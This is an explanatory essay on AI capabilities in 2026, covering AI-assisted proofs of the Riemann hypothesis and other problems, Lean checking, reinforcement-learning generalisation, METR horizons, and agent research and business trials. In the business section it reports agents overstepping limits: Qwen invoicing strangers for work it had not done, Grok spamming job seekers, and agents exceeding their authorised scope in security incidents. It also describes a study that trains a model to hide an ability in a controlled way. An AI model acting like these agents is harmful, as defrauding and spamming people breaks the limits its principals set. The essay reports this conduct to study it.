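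In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, a fairly famous open question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of open problems, conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only barely faster than n. The model found a counterexample. According to the website of Lean, a program for checking proofs, Google DeepMind announced in the same month that its AlphaProof Nexus had solved nine Erdős problems without human help.

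OpenAI followed in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said in a press release that nobody had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

OpenAI made a much larger release on 6 October with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the release contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, so if each family counts as one success, the model succeeded on about 9%. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture,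 an important question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

Many of the October proofs come with a version that a computer can check, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves.

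### The Navier–Stokes claims

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is any outside force, such as the push of a stirring spoon. The first equation sets the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid equal to the combined effect of friction, pressure and the outside force. The second means the fluid does not compress.

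The open question was whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The institute accepts either a proof that the flow always stays smooth without an outside force, or an example of a smooth starting flow that breaks down, with or without a smooth outside force.

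In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a forced version of the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI claims that the solution breaks down for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says the work took a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars.

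OpenAI provided both a written proof and a Lean version, but the two don't match, so even a sound Lean proof wouldn't show that the written argument is sound. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an October paper on the mismatch by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen. In November, Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* still treated OpenAI's result as unsettled.

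On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper that claims a stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The Fields Medalist Terence Tao described the proof as readable but incomplete.

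### The Riemann hypothesis

The same day, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, and he did not write a paper.

Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum makes sense only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but the function has a standard extension to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

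The zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a smooth estimate. If the hypothesis is true, then for x of at least 2,657, the number of primes up to x differs from the usual estimate by less than

√x × log x / (8π)

There are 78,498 primes up to one million. The estimate is about 78,628, which is off by 130, well within the limit of 550. OpenAI's October release included a weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This result gives a possible error of very roughly x^(7/8) instead of √x. For x equal to a trillion, that is about 32 billion instead of one million.

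Few people expected a proof of the full hypothesis so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

#### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. In outline, to bound the number of points on a curve, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at each point (as x² is zero twice at x = 0). A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, unless it is zero everywhere. If the degree is 1,100 and every point counts ten times, the curve has at most 110 points. Checking for repeated zeros requires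 derivatives, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers.

thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account at length. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two quite different approaches that he knew from a toy version of the problem, and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real one. There, they considered replacing repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude suggested how long to make the chain: √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X. Alpöge says that there were tens of contributions like this and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. In a footnote, he admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

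His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November. By August, Claude had also found a partial result about the zeros, which Anthropic describes as a byproduct of a request to tackle the full hypothesis. So the specialist and the model built the proof on other recent results, some of them also produced by AI. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

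There is no sign that Claude copied the proof from someone else. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, had been working on his own proof without AI for almost 12 years, and an unfinished 940-page draft of it appeared the same day. But Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral adviser, says in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* that the draft takes a completely different approach. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours of its release.

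### What Lean checks

In Lean, mathematicians write a proof so precisely that a program can check every step. This is a very small example:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (f : p → q) (g : q → r) : p → r :=
  fun h => g (f h)
```

The first line states that if p implies q, and q implies r, then p implies r. The letters f and g stand for proofs of the two assumptions. The second line is the proof. It takes any proof h of p, uses f to turn it into a proof of q, and uses g to turn that into a proof of r. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that f and g are each applied to a proof of the right statement. If the second line had f (g h) instead, the kernel would reject it, because g takes a proof of q and h is a proof of p. The kernel checks a 17-million-line proof in the same way, whether a person or a model wrote it.

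Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean community had answers for the Riemann proof within about a day:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? Alpöge used the definition that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had introduced. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. People read the definitions by hand to confirm this.
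- Does the code compile? Sutherland and others found that it did.
- Does it prove that statement? A model could in principle cheat by redefining the zeta function as something simpler. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's own. The code also contained no "sorry", the word that lets an author skip a step in Lean, and added no assumptions to Lean's three standard axioms.
- Could it exploit a bug in the kernel? Several kernels that different people wrote in different programming languages accepted the proof, and they are unlikely to share a bug. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

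On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that a few of the longest checks were still running the next morning, but none had found an error. He also points out that the generalised version of the hypothesis in the code covers only Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, although the name often applies to broader families. A woman who says she is a physics graduate student made a widely shared claim to have refuted the proof, but Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, reports that experts stand by the proof.

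The kernel doesn't check whether added assumptions are true. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider class of zeta functions. Its code compiles but assumes three theorems from the literature, and someone still has to check that the code's statements of these theorems match the published versions. The kernel's check also doesn't show who had an idea first or why a theorem is true.

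### Shorter versions and the missing explanation

When the proof came out, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Experts couldn't make sense of his note. One told Quanta Magazine that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Alpöge also wrote in the note that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said the figure was a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he added that the Lean code was "full of garbage" but compiled.

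He was right that much of the code was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is easier to read and a compact one of about 76,000. Both prove the same main theorems as the original. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version the next day and the software found no errors. So more than 99% of the original length did not reflect the theorem's difficulty. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains that mathematicians call the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one its de Bruijn factor. Nobody can calculate it for the Riemann hypothesis yet because there is no finished human version.

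Rubinstein has also described the main argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises. The argument connects primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so if a separate argument shows that its size is less than a million, it must be zero.

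The proof still lacks a full explanation. Rubinstein wrote his account with help from several AI models, and a 265-page version did not include readable proofs of some intermediate results. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, also relied heavily on AI, and nobody independent had fully reviewed them by about the start of December. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says that some Fields medallists were starting to understand the proof. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

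### How training can go beyond its examples

A model trained only to imitate human proofs would tend to write proofs that look like them. Reinforcement learning lets a model improve on the proofs it has seen, as long as a verifier can check its attempts. OpenAI hasn't named the model behind its October results, so outsiders can't describe its training in detail, but the general method is well known. A model picks each word partly at random, so its attempts at the same problem differ, and some combine steps in ways that no training text does. The verifier might compare the final answer with a known one, or run a proof through Lean. If an unusual attempt passes, training makes its steps more likely, and the improved model can go on to harder problems.

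KataGo improved in a similar way, with the result of each game as the check. The method works only if some attempts succeed. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success in a batch of 64. If the rate is once in 10,000, the chance falls to 0.6%, and training usually has nothing to reinforce. But practice on easier problems can raise the model's chance of solving harder ones.

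*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system and one of the best-documented examples. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, and Lean checked its attempts. For a very hard problem, it generated many variations of that problem and trained on them before answering, so some of its training data came from the test question.

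A verifier also helps after training. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will write the whole proof correctly about once in 1,024 attempts. If Lean checks each step as the model writes it, and the model retries until the step passes, it needs about 20 tries at single steps to finish. Real proofs are harder, since a step can be valid without helping to finish the proof, so the search also needs a way to determine when to go back. But wrong guesses that Lean catches only use computing time, so the compounding errors that limited the multiplication models of 2023 matter much less.

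### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c out of n sampled attempts were correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose 5 of 100 attempts were correct and k is 10. The chance that ten attempts picked at random are all wrong is 95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91, or about 0.58, so pass@10 is about 0.42. For a single attempt it is 0.05.

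Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and overtook them. In one comparison on a contest of 30 problems, the original model solved four that the trained model never did, and there were none for which the reverse was true. Two made-up problems show how this can happen:

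| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.4% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A, but the model no longer uses the approach that sometimes solved problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training methods of the time mostly helped models find solutions already within their reach.

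One problem with this evidence is that a lucky guess counts as a success. Answers in the contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems and found correct reasoning, so luck can't explain all the successes. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead even with many attempts.

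Longer training also seems to matter. For *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original had failed in every attempt. It improved most on tasks the original did badly. On some mathematics tests where the original was already strong, the trained model did slightly worse than the original when both had many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

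Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two. Models trained by reinforcement learning on single operations did not gain this ability, nor did models trained to imitate correct solutions to the two-step problems. In this experiment, at least, the model learned a general skill of combining operations, which the small transformers trained from scratch on similar problems had lacked.

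All of these experiments used much smaller models than the ones behind the 2026 proofs. The distinction is also less clear for a proof that nobody has found. A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts even an untrained one would eventually produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Daniel Litt uses a similar image of a library that holds every possible book. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, used it to say that Alpöge had found the right volume and taken it off the shelf. Making a proof a million times more likely may count as "only" improving reliability, but it can determine whether anyone ever finds the proof. For open problems, it therefore seems more useful to compare what models can do in a practical number of attempts.

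### New combinations or new concepts

A model can go beyond its training data by combining known methods in a new way, or by inventing a concept that mathematicians didn't have. So far the evidence for new combinations is much stronger. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, pointed out that OpenAI's model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove the unit distance conjecture, though he thought no human deserved credit for the solution itself. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Tao had a similar first impression.

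Combining known methods can itself be a major discovery. In March, Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked. Rubinstein's outline suggests that Claude and Alpöge may have found such a connection. The idea of using a long chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros is perhaps the best candidate for a new concept, but it came out of Claude and Alpöge's joint work, and Alpöge had supplied the toy version. If OpenAI's account of the prompts is accurate, the October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, though people have checked those results less thoroughly.

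Some of the new ideas may be quite simple. OpenAI's paper on the weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis was 49 pages long, but within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. If so, the model found a short argument that specialists had missed, but the length of the paper obscured it.

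Mathematicians have given different assessments of how much they have gained. Tao compared the Riemann work to strip-mining and said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, thought the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. These views are compatible, since Tao was describing what people had learned so far. Mathematicians usually judge a new concept's importance by how often they use it in later work, and a few weeks is too soon to tell. Axiom Math's extension is an early sign that the method is useful elsewhere, if the three theorems it assumes are correct.

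## Research and business tasks without an automatic check

No program can check the quality of a research paper or a new business the way Lean checks a proof or the ARC-AGI-3 software checks whether a player has finished a level. Someone has to read the paper or wait for customers, and even then people may disagree about how good the work was. AI agents now do a good deal of research and business work, but much of the evidence on how well they do it comes from very small trials or from companies measuring their own models.

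### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how long a task AI models can handle is the time horizon. It comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, this is a logistic curve, and the horizon is the task length at which it crosses 50%. If a task takes a person time t, the curve has the form

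chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. So a four-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can reliably do four hours of human work, and its horizon is only one hour if someone needs it to succeed 80% of the time.

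Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its success rate would drop off. Two models with true horizons of 10 and 40 hours might get nearly the same results on these tasks, and METR could not tell which was better.

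*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks extend the scale, but one rough figure for several models still doesn't rank them, and the human times for the added tasks are estimates.

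METR's original tasks all had answers a program could score, and a longer scale doesn't change that. METR listed this among the ways its tasks differ from real work. None of the tasks involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and few had penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure is almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, since a rise from minutes to hours on the same kind of task is a real improvement, but it may not carry over to other kinds of tasks.

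The November update therefore included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### OpenAI's measurements of its own agents

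The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete tasks given by the company's researchers. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's examples with figures from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

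| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

All of these figures are estimates. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 21 succeed, 39 fail and 40 have no clear outcome. The reported rate would be 21 out of 60, or 35%, but the real one could be anywhere from 21% to 61%. Leaving out uncertain outcomes also gives more weight to work with a clear result, so the figures are least informative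 about the tasks that are hardest to judge. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the details may have changed.

The rise since March may also partly reflect a change in the tasks, since Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which ones they delegate. This could have raised the rate if researchers learned what agents are good at, or lowered it if they started to trust agents with harder work. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, so the success rates are little guide to how well agents would choose research directions. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review.

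Another weakness is that OpenAI measured itself, and nobody outside the company checked the individual tasks. Still, a company that only wanted to impress people would probably not have published the 25% figure.

#### Why the benchmark and the office disagree

Fitting a curve of METR's form to the two October figures gives a rough horizon for OpenAI's agents. If the figures stand for tasks of 3 and 6 hours, the curve crosses 50% success at a little over two hours and 80% at about 17 minutes. Naam makes a more careful estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's benchmark to the newest models give a horizon about 33 times as long as his OpenAI figure.

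Part of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. A five-hour benchmark task might therefore take an OpenAI researcher half an hour. Naam's other explanation, that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, would then account for the remaining difference, which is roughly threefold.

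The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. If 15% of requests are impossible or badly worded, an agent can succeed at most 85% of the time, even on the shortest tasks, so its measured 80% horizon will be very short. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but nobody outside the companies can check how much it does.

### Two research questions and two rejected papers

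*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on whole research projects. The projects used the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The first question was how the personas of language models are structured and how people can control them. The second was how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, got six days on each question, with $3,000 for its own use of the model, separate funds for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

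The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The engineering had gone well, though. The agents fixed crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted the outcome, 9 had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents failed mainly in deciding what to do. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on personas, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. In the other, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

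The agents also had warnings from a separate copy of the model, which reviewed their drafts. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of running the better experiments they needed. They could have afforded those experiments, since each agent finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

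This result warrants caution because it covers only two papers and the graders may have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about superintelligence. But bias can't fully explain the result, because both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit and the organisers would have rejected them without review. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems. Nobody has reported the same test with GPT-6 Astra or later models.

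### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Newer models took part in a business test by Andon Labs, a company that builds and tests AI-run businesses. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and losses of 15 small online businesses that AI models invented and ran. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the conditions. Each business started on 30 November with $1,000, a bank account, a website and no human staff. It could not contact strangers to sell to them, and it had to deliver within 24 hours. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money:

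| Model | Businesses | Sales | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $1,282 | $256 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising and took the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. A model that did nothing would have lost nothing and beaten all three, so the ranking is a poor guide to business ability. Fable's businesses included one selling funeral programmes and one selling energy reports to builders. Fable brought in $698 but spent more than that on advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical rate of about 4% for businesses run by people.

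Nobody ran the same test with people, and many new businesses would presumably lose money in their first three days. These agents could not find quick profits, but that is weak evidence of how they would do over a year. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson is much more positive about an older project, an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office. He told Fortune (2026) that after a year, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He has an interest in saying so, but he could still be right despite the three-day result. An agent that has run a shop for a year has had many sales and complaints to learn from, and the people who maintain it have had time to improve it.

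*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, 2026) describes a September test in which a looser goal led to worse behaviour. Seven models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Agents also exceeded their authorised scope in several security incidents in 2026, one of which led OpenAI to pause some of its training. Systems that perform poorly outside their training data can therefore still go beyond their instructions.

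### Why these tasks may be harder to learn

One proposed cause is a shortage of training examples with clear scores. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test worked for six days on each paper. If a maths problem takes three minutes to attempt and check, a model could make 2,880 attempts in that time, one after another. It is also hard to tell from a rejection which of the agent's many decisions caused it.

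Developers could try using an AI reviewer in place of an automatic check. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable one could lead to quick progress, and their AI reviewers did reject two bad papers. But the test included no good papers, so it can't show whether the reviewers would recognise one. If they rejected everything, a model would learn nothing from them.

Another possible cause is that the agent has to infer what people want. Lee notes that in real workplaces it isn't always clear what needs doing, and that goals may change as people work. In the business tests, Astra got this wrong by following a written rule beyond its likely purpose, and Qwen by pursuing its goal without the limits that most people would take for granted. Models get little practice at judging a rule's purpose or recognizing unstated limits from tests with one correct answer.

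A third explanation is distribution shift. After pretraining, developers usually post-train a model on a chosen collection of tasks and hope that the improvement will carry over to whatever users ask for. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that there will always be some gap between the training tasks and users' requests, and that no robust method ensures that good behaviour carries across it.

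The available figures aren't enough to separate these causes. OpenAI's breakdown doesn't fit the first cause very well, because code for serving models has the lowest success rate even though programmers can test whether it runs and how fast. The company's private code may differ a lot from the code in its models' training data, or these tasks may be longer. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether their agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become stuck on an early conclusion. The agents had at least some of the ability, since a copy of the same model had noticed the problems in the drafts.

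### Models built to fail in a controlled way

Barzdukas and colleagues show how training can hide an ability that a model still has. They took Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, and a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each question came in two versions that differed only in a label at the start, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The experiment had two stages:

1. The researchers trained the model to imitate 1,500 example answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B. Bob does the reverse. Both begin by giving their name, so it is easy to see which one is answering. After this stage, the model answered as each of them about half the time.
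2. They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, and rewarded correct answers. The reward did not depend on the name.

The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on label A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on label B fell from 40% to zero. The questions were the same, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

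A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Suppose the two characters' behaviour stays fixed and training changes only how often each appears. Character i appears with probability

wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / (sum of exp(ηⱼ) over all characters)

and training changes the adjustable number ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

where rᵢ is the character's average reward on the training questions. Say Alice earns 0.6 on label A and Bob earns 0. At the start each has a probability of 0.5, so the average reward is 0.3. Alice's number then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. This continues until Bob has practically disappeared. Behaviour on label B never enters the calculation.

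Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two characters tie for the highest average reward in training, the one that started out more common becomes even more common relative to the other. A third character, Carol, who answers correctly under both labels, would be better for users than Alice, but she earns no more than Alice on label A. If Carol starts out rarer than Alice, training makes her even rarer relative to Alice.

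The same basic pattern appeared in larger models, including one with 27 billion weights, and when the two sets of questions came from different tests instead of having artificial labels. In another version that used years as labels, training on tasks labeled 2025 improved the model on those tasks but left it doing badly on tasks labeled 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks fixed its performance on them but left it as bad as before on the 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent work would always find that it did well on the past year's tasks, while users would keep seeing it fail on new ones.

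The researchers planted these failures deliberately, and they don't expect ordinary failures to look much like them. The experiments show that a model can succeed in training and fail completely elsewhere, but they don't show that this happened to OpenAI's agents or to the ones that ran businesses. They are more useful in practice for testing methods of predicting failures, because researchers who know exactly where a model will fail can check whether a method finds the fault before they try the method on a commercial model.

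## How a superintelligence would differ

Developers can retrain a model each time it fails on something new, but they only learn what was new after the failure. People often expect a superintelligence not to have this problem. Whether they are right depends partly on the definition of superintelligence, and most definitions only compare a system's results with people's.

### Definitions and kinds

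In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would do every kind of intellectual work far better than even the cleverest person. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a slightly weaker definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes along with many others. Under his definition, a superintelligence has to surpass people only in "virtually all domains of interest", so it could still be bad at a few things.

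*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence much more strictly, by comparing the system with whole organisations. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited technology they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

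Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A program that thought like a good engineer at a million times the speed would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. An example would be a million copies of a human-level researcher that divide up a search for new battery materials.
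- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster. The usual comparison is with chimpanzees, which can't learn quantum theory however much time they have.

These forms suit different tasks. A million copies would help a great deal with evaluating a million candidate materials, but much less with a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

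### How well and how widely

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, separate how well a system performs from how widely. They compare it with adults who have the relevant skill, except at the lowest level of AI:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
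| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri | None |
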